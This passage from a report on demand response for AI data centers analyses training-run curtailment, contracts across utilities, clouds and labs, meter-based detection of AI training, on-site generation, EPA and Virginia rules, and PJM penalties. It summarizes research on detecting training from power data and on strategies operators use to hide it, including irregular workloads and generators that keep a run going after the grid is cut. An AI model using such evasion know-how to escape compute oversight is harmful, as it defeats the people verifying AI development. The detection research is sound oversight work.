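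Li then estimated how much of that the operator could remove at once by stopping all low-priority jobs, and found it was 3.55 MW on average, or a little over 6% of the total. The jobs accounted for 5.99 MW, but their chips would still have drawn 2.44 MW while idle. A utility could depend on less than the average. For a four-hour call, the fleet could have offered 2.32 MW with 95% reliability, and for a 24-hour call only 1.95 MW. Holding back new jobs added almost nothing, because very few of the high-priority jobs that could in theory wait had spent an hour or more in the queue.

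The operator could therefore cut the load by a few percent without interrupting or slowing any of Alibaba's high-priority training, but this would not be possible for a cut as deep as the one in Phoenix. That cut would be about 14 MW, and all the low-priority jobs together with the high-priority training and offline inference used just under 16 MW. Even with the idle chips switched off, and leaving aside savings on cooling, the operator would have to stop most of that work or slow the services that people were using at the time.

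Alibaba's fleet ran a mixture of jobs. A campus built mainly for one training run might have even less low-priority work to shed, in which case a fairly small power cut would affect the run. But the operator would know this when negotiating the contract, and could bargain for a smaller cut or buy batteries.

### From the utility's customer to the AI lab

Google can settle all of this internally when it signs the power contract, runs the building and trains the model. Many AI labs rent their machines, so the decision has to pass through several firms. In Phoenix, for example, Oracle ran the data center, a Databricks platform scheduled the jobs, and Conductor sent its commands through that platform and through NVIDIA's tool for limiting chip power. The arrangement worked because all of them had agreed to take part.

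In an ordinary commercial arrangement, each firm has a contract with the next one and controls only part of the system. The details vary, but a typical division looks like this:

| Firm | What it can do during a call | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Ask its customer for a cut | Total power at the meter |
| Building's owner | Ask tenants to cut, or disconnect part of the building | Power used by each tenant or room |
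| Cloud company | Cap chips or withdraw machines | Which customer has which chips, and how busy they are |
| AI lab | Slow, pause or move its own jobs | What each job is and how urgent it is |

If the building's owner signs the power contract, it cannot pause a training run itself, so it needs a lease clause that obliges the cloud company to cut power use on request. The cloud company needs a similar clause in its contract with the AI lab. If either clause is missing, the firm that needs it must still deliver the promised reduction but has no agreed way to get it from its customer. It would have to find the reduction elsewhere, for example by cutting other tenants' power or using backup generation, or accept the consequences of falling short.

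The contract between the cloud company and its customer, usually called a service-level agreement, sets the performance the customer can expect and so limits how far the cloud company may slow a job. Colangelo and colleagues wrote after the Phoenix test that such agreements "will need to evolve", and that customers might accept a flexible tier in return for a lower price or better access to chips. Under such an agreement, the AI lab would choose how exposed it was to curtailment when it rented the machines. A lab that paid for the strictest tier would avoid most curtailments of its training run, and the cuts would fall on other customers.

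The cloud company may not know what it is slowing. Colangelo and colleagues note in their study of power caps that the software managing a cluster's power typically has no information about what kind of model or task a machine is running. They had to estimate how well a job would tolerate a cap from signs such as how heavily it used the chip's memory. A cloud company using such a cap could slow a frontier run without anyone there having decided to.

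### What the meter reveals

The utility could not tell from the meter alone which computing the operator had cut. On the hypothetical campus, the meter would read 450 MW after a 50 MW cut whether the operator had slowed the training run or paused small jobs. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) makes the general point that power caps and scheduling make a site's load depend on its operator's internal policies, which the utility may be unable to see unless the two sides exchange models and measurements.

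A faster meter could help distinguish training from inference. Training on many chips repeats a cycle about once a second, in which the chips use a lot of power to compute, then less to exchange results. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the training cycle as its timing drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of sites that were running the inference they had declared.

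The meter has to take at least two readings a second, or 600 in five minutes, each averaged over no more than half a second. TVA scores its PowerFlex customers on one reading per five minutes, and averaging over that long removes the beat completely.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight strategies that operators might use to hide their training. Only one worked well. Drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, and in small-scale experiments the irregular schedule needed 93 to 267% more computing to train a model equally well.

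In principle, the same meter could show whether a call had affected a training run. The beat would disappear if the operator paused the run, and would probably slow down if the operator capped the chips. Kimpson and colleagues did not set out to measure this, and their data came from a model of a data center in which one run dominated the load. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger the method, and enough battery storage between the chips and the meter would erase the signal. Even a perfect reading would show only that some large synchronized job had slowed or stopped, not which model was being trained, by which lab or for what purpose.

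Ordinary meter readings are enough to rule out a large training run at a site if the site cuts nearly all its power and has no other supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how countries might check each other's compliance, relies on this inference. It proposes unplugging a data center from both its primary and its backup supply as an emergency measure, then checking the result using the site's power draw and what is known of its own generators. A cut of 10 or 30% would not rule out a large training run.

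### Whether a caller can ask for more

The programs and standards with public terms don't name the workloads to cut or require a report on each job after a call, though utilities could in theory write contracts that do either. EPRI's Flex MOSAIC, a framework released in March 2026 for describing flexible loads, classifies them by notice, duration, frequency, depth, speed of response and availability. More than 50 organizations, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and MISO, have signed a letter supporting it. EPRI designed it to be technology-neutral, so a site gets the same rating whether it pauses training or responds in another way.

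Existing programs also define the customer's obligation as a quantity of electricity. *PowerSlider* (2026), a paper on serving AI models during demand-response calls, describes a program at the California utility PG&E that gives 15 to 30 minutes' notice of cuts lasting up to six hours, at most ten times a month. The customer chooses its own protected demand, which must be at least 15% below its peak. In Texas, up to 450 MW of flexible computing load follows instructions from ERCOT every five minutes. ERCOT controls the power very closely, but the instructions still concern only the amount of electricity. TVA's Load Reduction Plan comes a little closer to specifying what is cut, since the customer has to describe the steps it will take, but the customer chooses those steps.

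Utilities have little reason to want a say in which jobs are cut. In London, National Grid and EPRI sent some unannounced requests to reduce power without knowing which jobs were running, and still got every reduction they asked for. Some jobs there started and finished several times an hour, so a list of workloads in a contract would soon have been out of date. Operators also have reasons to withhold this detail. *Refined Thompson Learning for Adaptive Bandits* (2026), a study of scheduling across several data centers, found that they are typically willing to share only coarse information, such as classes of flexibility, total power or past usage statistics. The study also notes that no formal grid code for data-center demand response is in place yet.

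Job-level reporting is technically possible. Conductor has to track the power use of individual jobs to work, and the London report, which National Grid and EPRI helped write, includes a chart of power use by job. A contract could require the same data after every call. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists a pilot by the municipal utility Silicon Valley Power with NVIDIA and Emerald AI among recent field demonstrations. The pilot involves two-way communication between the utility and the data center, which could mean job-level reports but could equally mean that the data center tells the utility how many megawatts it has available.

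Reliability rules are starting to require more information from data centers. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued its most serious type of alert about computing loads, which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centers (NERC, 2026). According to EEPower, the measures include direct communication between grid operators and these customers, and a review when a facility changes from one type of computing to another. A grid operator might learn that a bitcoin mine had become an AI training site without learning which model it was training.

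The alert also asks transmission companies to install recorders that capture rapid electrical changes at these sites. The recorders are meant to show how a facility behaves during a disturbance, Utility Dive reported. If one ran continuously and kept its data, it might also pick up the once-a-second beat that Kimpson and colleagues look for. Someone would still need a reason to look for it and the right to use the data that way.

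## When grid demand falls but computing continues

A utility's meter records the power that enters a site from the grid, which can be far less than the machines inside are using. At any moment,

power drawn from the grid = power used on the site − power supplied on the site

Demand-response agreements generally limit only the power a data center draws from the grid. An operator can therefore comply by using less power, including for cooling, or by supplying more of its own from generators or batteries.

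On-site supply changes what a call can do to a training run. On the invented 500 MW campus, where training takes 300 MW, a required cut of 350 MW forced the run to give up at least 150 MW. If the site can add S megawatts of its own supply, that minimum becomes

the larger of 0 and C − S − (L − T)

where C is the required cut, L the site's normal draw and T the training run's share of it. With 150 MW of generators, the run loses nothing. The utility's meter reads 150 MW in both cases.

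Turning down the cooling would not reduce grid demand much without disrupting computing. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-center operators, points out that in cold weather there is often little mechanical cooling to reduce. In hot weather the cooling runs close to full capacity, and cutting it can slow or shut down the computers within minutes.

### Ways to comply without computing less

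Many data centers already own diesel generators for power failures. The Sierra Club counted 10,500 at data centers in Northern Virginia, totaling nearly 27 GW, according to CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026). These generators can run for as long as fuel is delivered, so air-pollution rules usually limit their use before fuel supply does. On-site generators are also an established part of demand response. In PJM's programs in 2024, diesel made up 73% of the generating capacity that customers had registered behind their meters, and natural gas made up 26%.

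Batteries respond almost instantly and produce no exhaust, but they run out. The ones that protect computers from a sudden outage typically last only minutes, long enough for the generators to start, while large grid batteries commonly run for two to four hours at full power. xAI's battery installation in Memphis is much bigger than an ordinary call would require. If each of the 720 Megapacks in the July 2026 satellite image stores about 4 megawatt-hours (MWh), roughly the size of Tesla's recent models, together they could replace 100 MW of grid power for more than a day.

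Calls to cut power use can outlast a four-hour battery. On July 2, 2026, when demand in PJM set an all-time record, the grid operator required customers with one or two hours' lead time to cut their use from 1:30 to 9:30 p.m. (Baker, 2026, *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*). It required cuts again the next day, for up to nine hours. A four-hour battery could have lasted through the first call only at half power, and would then have had to recharge overnight.

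Some sites have their own permanent power plants. COMPASS (2026), a University of Texas paper, covers arrangements that range from plants behind the customer's meter to isolated systems with no grid connection. A 300 MW data center that always gets 200 MW from its own turbines draws only 100 MW from the grid, so losing the grid completely would reduce its power by at most a third. But turbines already running at full output cannot make up for a cut, and 100 MW of spare turbines would cost $200 million before fuel, at an illustrative $2,000 per kilowatt. Companies mostly build on-site plants because they cannot get enough grid power soon enough, as xAI did in Memphis.

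Federal air rules have loosened for some of these plants. A January 2026 rule significantly reduces permit obligations for certain turbines that qualify as temporary, according to Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). In July, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) said that its Acid Rain Program does not apply to power plants with no connection to a public grid. PJM, by contrast, is moving toward stricter rules. It has let customers subtract on-site generation from their load, which lowers their grid charges, but Utility Dive reports that it has proposed new requirements for such customers above a 50 MW threshold.

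An operator with several campuses can also move work from one to another, as Williams and colleagues did between Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. This can last as long as the second campus has spare chips, and the cost is mostly from keeping those chips available. Moving a training run is harder because the operator must find thousands of suitable, closely connected chips that are not already busy. Transferring the data is easier, since a trillion-parameter model might have a 16-terabyte checkpoint, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in about 21 minutes.

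An operator can meet a local call by moving work to another campus, but this does not help with a regional shortage if both campuses are in the region. Ashburn and Chicago are both in PJM. On July 2 PJM called on customers across its whole territory who had at least an hour's lead time, so moving jobs between the two cities would have lowered demand in one part of a strained system and raised it in another. But for customers on 30 minutes' notice, the call took effect an hour earlier in the Virginia zone than in the Chicago zone. During that hour, an operator could have complied in Virginia by sending work to Illinois.

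### Federal limits on backup generators

Most backup generators at data centers count as emergency engines, which may meet looser pollution standards because they are supposed to run rarely. The federal rule, which the eCFR publishes online, sets no time limit on running them in an emergency. It allows 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing, and the owner may use up to 50 of those hours for other purposes. Ordinary demand response and peak shaving are not among them. The owner may run an engine as part of a paid arrangement only if all of these conditions hold:

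- The local balancing authority (the body that matches supply and demand in an area) or the local network operator dispatches the engine.
- The purpose is to relieve limits on local lines that could otherwise lead to a loss of supply.
- The dispatch follows specific reliability standards or guidelines.
- The power serves only the site itself or the local network.
- The owner, or the body that dispatches the engine, records who gave the instruction and under which standard.

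An engine that runs outside these limits loses its emergency status and must meet the stricter standards for ordinary engines. The rule once also let emergency engines run for emergency demand response, but a court struck down that permission in 2015, and EPA (2022) amended the regulations to match.

In 2025 EPA relaxed its reading of the conditions that remained. Duke Energy had asked whether they were met by PowerShare Mandatory 50, a demand-response program that uses customers' backup generators for up to 50 hours a year. The program starts the generators when the first of three levels of grid emergency alert is in force and the second is imminent. EPA agreed that the program qualified, although in 2013 it had rejected the first level as a trigger, as Kirkland's *New EPA Guidance Clarifies When Data Centers and Other Operators May Utilize* (2025) explains. EPA then cited the program as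 an example in its *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025).

EPA (2025) also said it was "evaluating more substantive changes". On October 1, 2026, the list of upcoming actions on EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* still included no change to the 50-hour rule. Hours that engines run under federal emergency orders do not count toward the limit. Fifty hours would cover 12 four-hour calls, but that is less than a third of the roughly 175 hours a year that Walsh and colleagues want from a flexible customer. The two July calls in PJM could have used 17 of the 50 hours in two days.

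PJM handles the permit problem by putting generators whose permits require a second-level alert in a separate category, which it calls on only after declaring that alert. Everything else can start earlier. On July 2 generators in this category had to run for at most three and a half hours, compared with up to eight for other customers. A PJM category does not override federal law, and PJM's *Demand Response Behind the Meter Generation (BTMG) and Environmental Permit Requirements* (2016) advises the firms that enroll customers to understand EPA's rules. Baker listed generators' emission limits, and how owners notify PJM of them, among the operational challenges of the July heat wave.

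### Why Virginia is harder

EPA's answer to Duke Energy is hard to apply to Virginia. Duke Energy (2025) told EPA that it is its own balancing authority in the Carolinas, outside any regional grid operator, whereas Virginia's two largest utilities, Dominion and Appalachian Power, belong to PJM. PJM is probably too large to count as "local", and a call for a regional shortage is probably not meant to relieve local lines. A utility might still qualify as the local network operator, and some calls fit the rule better. On the evening of July 2, for example, PJM ordered immediate reductions in three zones, including Dominion's, to protect the transmission system. *Some large Virginia customers face hurdles to using generators for demand response* (Freedman, 2026) describes the decision to sign up as difficult for these customers.

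Cleaner engines solve only part of the problem. The Code of Virginia refers to a "Tier 4 equivalent" standard for data-center permit applications from July 1, 2026. This standard requires equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and soot from the exhaust. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law* (2026) reports that state law limits generators meeting older standards to emergencies and testing, while those that meet the new one could run at other times. A proposal to make batteries the first choice for backup power and limit diesel to 500 hours a year failed, according to Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax*.

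Even a Tier 4 generator will not qualify for the demand-flexibility programs that Virginia created in 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Electric demand flexibility programs; high energy demand customers; reporting requirements* (2026) requires the state's regulator to exclude generating resources that emit carbon, which rules out gas turbines as well as diesel engines. A Virginia operator could therefore pay for cleaner engines and get permission to run them more often, but still be unable to use them in its utility's program, though PJM's own programs might accept them.

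The state programs will be voluntary for customers of at least 25 MW that use power fairly steadily. Dominion and Appalachian Power must propose theirs by January 15, 2027, and the regulator must decide by the end of that November. The utilities have to analyze batteries, running chips more slowly and moving work to other places. They also have to consider letting a data center pay other customers to cut their use, for instance by insulating homes or replacing electric heaters with heat pumps. A data center that complied this way would not need to reduce its own grid draw or its computing.

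### One call, three responses

Suppose a utility calls on a 300 MW data center to cut its grid draw by 100 MW for four hours. The site has to replace or forgo

100 MW × 4 hours = 400 MWh

The table compares three responses using round, assumed prices. The battery costs $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage and is used for 25 calls a year for 15 years. The site already owns the generators, which burn 0.07 gallons of diesel per kilowatt-hour at $4 a gallon. Each AI chip uses 1.5 kW, including its share of cooling, and would otherwise earn $2 an hour.

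| Response | What it takes | Cost of this call | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 400 MWh of usable storage, costing $100 million | About $270,000 | None |
| Diesel generators | About 39 engines of Northern Virginia's average size and 28,000 gallons of fuel | About $110,000 | None |
| Pausing jobs | Switching off about 67,000 chips | About $530,000 | A third of the site's computing for four hours |

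The generators are cheapest here because the owner bought them for another purpose, but an operator could use them only where air-quality rules allow. The battery's cost per call depends heavily on how often the utility calls. With five calls a year instead of 25, each call would cost about $1.3 million, unless the battery also earned money in other ways. The battery must also recharge after each call. If it loses 15% of the energy along the way and recharges over ten hours, the site will draw about 347 MW while it recharges, which is more than normal.

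Pausing needs no new equipment, so it is attractive when calls are rare. But if the operator left the chips idling, it would have to pause about 170 MW of work to save 100 MW, based on the ratio Li estimated for Alibaba's low-priority jobs, and the cost would rise to roughly $900,000. If the operator instead capped the power of every chip, the site would lose about 26% of its speed and $420,000 of computing. This assumes that the whole site's power would fall in step with the chips' and that the jobs would behave like the median dense model Colangelo and colleagues measured. These sums leave out the credit for taking part and, more importantly, the value of getting connected years sooner.

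An eight-hour call would double the generators' fuel bill and the loss from pausing. The battery would be empty halfway through, so the operator would have to find another 400 MWh or start cutting computing jobs.

### Which agreements accept a substitute

None of the public terms of the data-center agreements requires computing to fall by a stated amount. Some agreements list what a data center may do instead, while in others this is unspecified or confidential.

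| Arrangement | How the customer can comply without computing less |
|---|---|
| PJM's emergency programs | On-site generators, if their permits allow it |
| Duke Energy's PowerShare Mandatory 50 | Backup generators that the utility dispatches |
| TVA's PowerFlex | TVA scores only metered power, so on-site supply would lower the reading |
| Virginia's planned programs | Batteries, moved work or cuts by other customers, if the regulator approves, but no carbon-emitting generators |
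| Google and Minnesota Power | Another product or mechanism that earns the same capacity credits, if both sides agree |
| Google and Indiana Michigan Power | Not public |
| OpenAI and Georgia Power | Not public |

Google comes closest to promising a real cut in computing, because it says it will limit or shift its machine-learning work under all five of its agreements. Limiting the work slows it down, but shifting it may only change where or when it runs, and the public description does not commit Google to less computing in total. TVA made batteries part of its arrangement with xAI from the start.

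### Why the difference matters

For the grid, it is sensible to accept generators and batteries as substitutes for cutting computing. If supply is 100 MW short, a site that draws 100 MW less solves the problem whether its chips are idle or its generators are running. A battery can respond faster than an operator can save a checkpoint, and its output does not depend on which jobs are in the queue. Requiring the computers to sit idle would make the service more expensive without benefiting the utility's other customers. Evolved Energy Research (2025), a consultancy, argues that planners should model both self-supply and flexible workloads, since each can make a data center easier to serve.

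The substitutes differ in some ways. Diesel exhaust affects people who live nearby, which is a good reason for Virginia to exclude diesel. A generator may fail to start, and moving work within a region does not reduce that region's demand. These are reasons to check pollution and grid demand, which a utility can do without asking whether a model is still training.

Someone trying to halt a computation cannot rely on the grid meter to show whether it has stopped. A site with enough generators could draw nothing from the grid, fully meeting the utility's request, while still training at full speed. Batteries would keep the run going for hours, and generators could keep it going for as long as fuel arrived. If the lab had saved a checkpoint and had chips elsewhere, it could also resume the run on another utility's grid, where the first utility's request would not apply. To stop the run and keep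 it stopped, an outside party would need control over the on-site supply and the other places where the lab could continue.

The air rules do not provide that control, because they restrict generators most during paid demand response, when the grid is still available, and least when the supply has failed. Kirkland notes that EPA's examples of emergency use include powering critical equipment when electricity from the local utility is interrupted. Regulators might treat an interruption differently if the customer had agreed to it for payment. But if an outside party cut the grid supply against the operator's will, the operator would have a strong argument that this was an emergency, when the federal rule does not limit how long generators can run.

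## What it costs an operator to ignore a call

If a demand-response agreement is enforced only by price, an operator without enough generators or batteries can still keep every machine running during a call. It controls its own equipment, so it can draw power as usual, but it loses money for not cutting. Under other agreements, someone else can physically cut the power, as Idaho Power can for some customers, and the operator can't prevent the cut by refusing.

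PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, points out in *IMM Comments on Proposed DR Penalties* (2026) that PJM's tariff says participants in its full emergency program are "required to reduce load" when called. PJM enforces this requirement with charges rather than by switching off the load itself, and for most calls it currently charges nothing for failing to comply.

### The usual remedies

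The mildest remedy is for the utility to withhold some or all of the credit for taking part. Many programs add an underperformance charge based on how far the customer's power use exceeded its limit. TVA can also raise a customer's protected demand after a failure, which lowers its future credits. The utility can also remove the customer from the program, but this threat only deters customers that want to stay.

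Some interruptible tariffs contain a buy-through clause, which lets the customer keep running during a call if it pays the market price for the power, often plus a fee. A customer that uses the clause has not broken its contract. Buy-through suits calls made because power is expensive, but it usually doesn't apply in an emergency, because there may be no spare power to buy.

Even at record power prices, buy-through would cost an AI data center less than pausing jobs. S&P Global reports that the day-ahead price for peak hours at PJM's West Hub reached $479 per megawatt-hour for July 2, 2026, a summer record, and $890 during a winter storm that January. A site asked to cut 100 MW for four hours could buy the 400 MWh for about $192,000 at the July price or $356,000 at the January price. Pausing jobs would cost about $530,000 under the previous section's assumptions.

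### How PJM's emergency program works

PJM's program can supply about 6,000 MW of accredited capacity in the year to May 2027, roughly 4% of what the grid operator has secured (PJM, 2025). Pete Langbein, who manages demand response at PJM, sets out the procedure in *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education* (2025).

PJM's operators decide when to call. They issue a pre-emergency call to avoid a shortage of reserve generation and an emergency call when they expect one. Each call specifies the zones, the start time and the customers' lead time, which is 30 minutes by default and 60 or 120 for those that need longer. Until May 2027, participants have to be available only from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. in the warmer months and from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. in the colder ones. From June 2027, they must be available every hour of the year, so a call could also interrupt a training run overnight.

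Most customers take part through a curtailment service provider, or aggregator, which passes on PJM's calls and tells PJM how large a cut to expect. PJM uses that forecast to decide how large a reduction to call for. Under the rules in PJM's *Load Management Performance Report* (2025), the aggregator is "fully responsible" for performance, so any charge from PJM goes to the aggregator, and a data center pays only if its private contract passes the charge on. PJM also adds up results across the affected area, so extra cuts by a factory can make up for a data center's failure to cut.

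PJM pays for energy by comparing metered use with a baseline of expected use. But to judge whether a customer kept its capacity promise in summer, it uses a different starting point:

PJM's score = (peak contribution − metered load) ÷ (peak contribution − protected demand)

The peak contribution is a fixed figure, typically based on the customer's use during five regional peaks. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to use the baseline here too.

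Suppose a data center has a peak contribution of 100 MW and a protected demand of 60 MW. If some of its machines are down for repairs and it is drawing 80 MW when the call comes, it can do nothing and score 50% under PJM's formula, but zero under the baseline formula. If the site has instead grown to 150 MW since its peak contribution was set, and it cuts 40 MW to reach 110 MW, it scores zero under PJM's formula and 44% under the baseline formula. Many AI data centers are still adding machines, so PJM's method could easily score them too low.

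### How participants performed

PJM called cuts on six days in the summer of 2025. The table combines Langbein's results with those in Monitoring Analytics' *DR Nonperformance Penalties* (2026).

| Date in 2025 | Cut promised | Cut delivered | PJM's score | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23 | 1,387 MW | 876 MW | 63% | 69% |
| June 24 | 4,053 MW | 2,936 MW | 72% | 71% |
| June 25 | 1,687 MW | 1,041 MW | 62% | 69% |
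| July 28 | 571 MW | 386 MW | 68% | 72% |
| July 29 | 4,038 MW | 2,607 MW | 65% | 70% |
| August 11 | 226 MW | 120 MW | 53% | 49% |

Participants scored 67% overall. They scored between 78% and 125% in the four earlier years since 2012 that had events, and 103% in tests the year before. Langbein said the reason for the drop was unclear, according to S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025). Aggregators delivered 61% of what they had promised, and local utilities delivered 112%. The scores cover all participants, so they don't show how data centers performed.

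One possible reason is that missed cuts no longer brought a penalty. PJM charges for them only during a Performance Assessment Interval (PAI), a period of more serious shortage in which it also judges power plants' performance. Until 2024, calling on demand response automatically triggered a PAI. It no longer does, and none of the six events in 2025 included one. Langbein (2026) noted in *Load Management and PRD performance proposed solution* that results were down on every day and in every hour, with no sign that customers were tiring of repeated calls.

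The next winter, on January 25, 2026, PJM called cuts in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones from 2:30 to 7 p.m. PJM put performance at about 100%, but Monitoring Analytics, its market monitor, put it at 58% in *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026). PJM counts a site above its peak contribution as zero instead of negative, and it credits a site that is already below its protected demand with overperforming. January 25 was a Sunday, and the monitor gives the example of a store that closes on Sundays.

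The monitor also asked aggregators why customers had fallen short. Some had chosen not to comply, but many others appeared unable to cut power use as promised in extreme cold, which a higher charge alone would not fix. PJM assessed no penalties.

PJM (2026) reports that it took eight more pre-emergency actions in May 2026. For the region-wide calls of July 2 and 3, S&P Global reported estimated performance of 6,113 and 5,037 MW. Baker gives the same figures as the reductions aggregators expected, and such forecasts were too high in 2025. Aggregators had until September 14 to submit the meter data needed to score performance. Neither day included a PAI.

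### The charge for a missed cut

To set the charge for a performance assessment interval (PAI), PJM takes the estimated annual cost of a new power plant, subtracts what the plant would earn from selling energy and other services, and divides by 30, the number of PAI hours it assumes in a year. PJM's *2026/2027 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2025) lists the net cost as $60,396 per megawatt, so a customer's aggregator currently owes about $2,013 for each megawatt-hour it fails to cut during a PAI, and nothing for failing to cut at other times.

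That will change in June 2028, because FERC (2026) accepted PJM's proposal to charge half the PAI rate for failures in other events, or about $1,140 per megawatt-hour at 2027/28 values. The commission agreed with PJM that such events strain the grid less and may be twice as common. A participant's total charges for a year cannot exceed one and a half times what the capacity auction would pay it.

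The monitor thinks the new charge is far too low. Its example is a 100 MW participant that earns $11.2 million a year for its capacity and ignores 12 hours of calls. The charge would be $1.37 million, so the participant would keep 87.8% of its revenue without cutting its load. At that rate, it would have to ignore about 99 hours of calls before the charges used up its revenue. A site in the Baltimore zone faced about 39 hours of calls in the summer of 2025 and would have kept around 60% of its revenue if it had ignored them all.

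Failing a test costs much more than failing in a real event. A participant that delivers nothing in a test can lose 120% of its capacity revenue. Today, an operator could ignore every ordinary call, pass a two-hour test announced the day before, and owe PJM nothing. Under the 2028 rules, a customer that PJM calls and scores in a real event will not need a test that year. An operator that planned to ignore calls would therefore be better off in a year with one real event than in a year with none.

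Monitoring Analytics would rather withhold capacity payments in proportion to the shortfall until the customer next performs or passes a test. This would cost the customer far more than the 2028 charge if it failed early in the year and didn't get another chance for months.

### The value of the computing

The value of a megawatt-hour of computing follows from what a chip earns and how much power it uses:

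value per megawatt-hour = 1,000 × rental price per chip-hour ÷ kilowatts per chip

At $2 an hour and 1.5 kW, this comes to $1,333. By comparison, Monitoring Analytics (2026) reports an average real-time energy price in PJM of $72.54 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, less than an eighteenth as much. The ordinary price of electricity therefore gives an operator almost no reason to switch off. The comparison with a penalty depends on more assumptions:

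- The rental price and the power per chip are the previous section's illustrative figures, and actual prices vary with the chip and the contract.
- Customers want every chip all the time, so the operator cannot make up lost hours later.
- The operator has no generators or batteries, and complies by switching chips off completely.
- The site pays the market price for power, which is $480 per megawatt-hour during the call.
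- PJM pays $1,425 for each megawatt-hour the site cuts, the figure Langbein uses for customers with an hour's notice.
- The aggregator passes on any charge in full, and other customers' cuts don't cancel it.
- The site keeps its annual capacity payment either way.

An operator that ignores a call buys the power, loses the payment for cutting, and pays any charge. The table shows the total for one megawatt-hour. The "no payment" column is for a site whose aggregator keeps the energy payment.

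| Type of call | Charge | Cost of ignoring it, full payment | Cost of ignoring it, no payment | Rental price above which ignoring is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a PAI, today | $0 | $1,905 | $480 | $2.86, or $0.72 with no payment |
| During a PAI, today | $2,013 | $3,918 | $2,493 | $5.88, or $3.74 with no payment |
| Outside a PAI, from June 2028 | $1,140 | $3,045 | $1,620 | $4.57, or $2.43 with no payment |

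At $2 per chip-hour, complying is cheaper in every case except an ordinary call today with no energy payment. The payment for cutting matters more than the penalty, which is zero for every call PJM made in the summer of 2025. The assumed payment looks realistic. PJM paid $36.5 million for the June 2025 cuts, which the monitor measured at 25,796 MWh. That is about $1,415 per MWh, although the two figures may be based on slightly different counts of the reductions.

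The result depends on the chip and on how the operator cuts power. A newer chip that rented for $4 an hour and used 2 kW would earn $2,000 per megawatt-hour, so ignoring an ordinary call today would be slightly cheaper even with the full payment. The same is true of the $2 chip if the operator leaves paused chips idling, because each megawatt-hour saved would then cost about $2,270 in lost work. Capping the chips' power would lower that cost to about $1,050. Diesel fuel would cost about $280 per megawatt-hour, so an operator allowed to run its generators would have no financial reason to ignore any of these calls.

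Computing can also be worth more to an operator than its rental price. If an AI lab could rent equivalent machines elsewhere for $2 an hour, it would have little reason to pay much more to keep its own running. But it may not find enough suitable chips for a large training run. In that case, a few hours near the end of a run could be worth more to it than any charge in the table.

At TVA, by contrast, most of the cost of refusing comes from the highest half hour. For the 10,750 kW site in the earlier example, refusing a four-hour call would cost at least $110,600, while complying would mean losing computing worth about $53,000. In a longer emergency, the charge for the highest half hour stays the same, but the lost computing keeps growing. At TVA's minimum energy charge, refusing becomes cheaper than complying after about ten hours, if the protected demand does not change and TVA does not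 halve the monthly credit. Mellinger called the penalty in Google's Indiana contract modest, but it is sealed, so nobody outside the case can make the same comparison.

### What the price comparison leaves out

A company that fails to deliver can also lose future business. PJM planned to reduce the capacity that aggregators scoring below 85% in summer 2025 could offer in the 2027/28 auction, unless they showed that they could deliver. *Load Management Event Performance (Summer 2025) and Associated Next Steps* (Langbein, 2025) gives the example of an aggregator with a score of 70%, whose 300 MW offer is cut to 263.5 MW. PJM's examples of acceptable evidence include new contract terms and controls. An aggregator therefore has reason to write a stricter contract with a data center that failed to deliver, or to stop working with it.

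The grid connection is worth much more than any of these payments. OpenAI's Georgia campus, for instance, is due to receive its power in phases until 2032. If OpenAI ignored a call in 2029, Georgia Power and its regulator would have good reason to delay the next phase or demand a remote switch. OpenAI would lose 8,760 hours of computing on 100 MW if that power came a year late, but only four hours by complying with a four-hour call for the same amount. Before counting any charges, ignoring the call would make sense only if it raised the risk of such a delay by less than about 0.05 percentage points. OpenAI could reduce the loss from a delay by buying chips later or using them elsewhere, but even if the loss were only a tenth as large, the threshold would still be about half a percentage point.

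Companies that want to connect more data centers also need utilities to believe their promises. Madaeni (2026), in *For data centers, demand flexibility is a responsibility*, a sponsored opinion piece, argues that firm commitments will earn the trust of grid operators and of the communities that pay for the grid. Madaeni has a clear stake in the subject, but the argument is sound, though limited. If a utility builds fewer power plants because a customer promised to cut its power use, and the customer then refuses, the utility will trust that customer less.

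This pressure depends on somebody noticing the failure. The utility can read its own meter, but PJM's published scores combine many customers, and the largest data-center contracts keep performance confidential. The pressure is also weaker on a company that already has all the power it needs, or that cares more about finishing one model than about its next campus. But many customers that fell short in 2025 were presumably connected long ago and had no new connection at stake, so their record may be a poor guide to what Google or OpenAI would do.

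## Rules that allow power to be cut without the operator's consent

Nearly all the cuts described so far apply to data centers that chose to sign a contract or join a program. Grid operators also have an older authority to cut power without the customer's consent. When demand exceeds supply and they have no other options, they order utilities to disconnect customers, usually in rotation, to keep the whole system from collapsing. Engineers call this firm load shed because it affects customers who pay for firm service, meaning power at all times.

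The national reliability standard for grid emergencies, EOP-011-4, requires plans for load shedding and defines three levels of energy emergency alert, with firm load shed at the third. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* quotes the requirement that, before requesting a third-level alert, the body that balances the grid must have every available power plant running and must have used its demand-response agreements. A data center that had signed no agreement could therefore expect to keep its power until load shedding began. Since 2025, Texas and the federal government have added powers that apply earlier or that reach large sites load shedding tended to miss.

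### Texas Senate Bill 6

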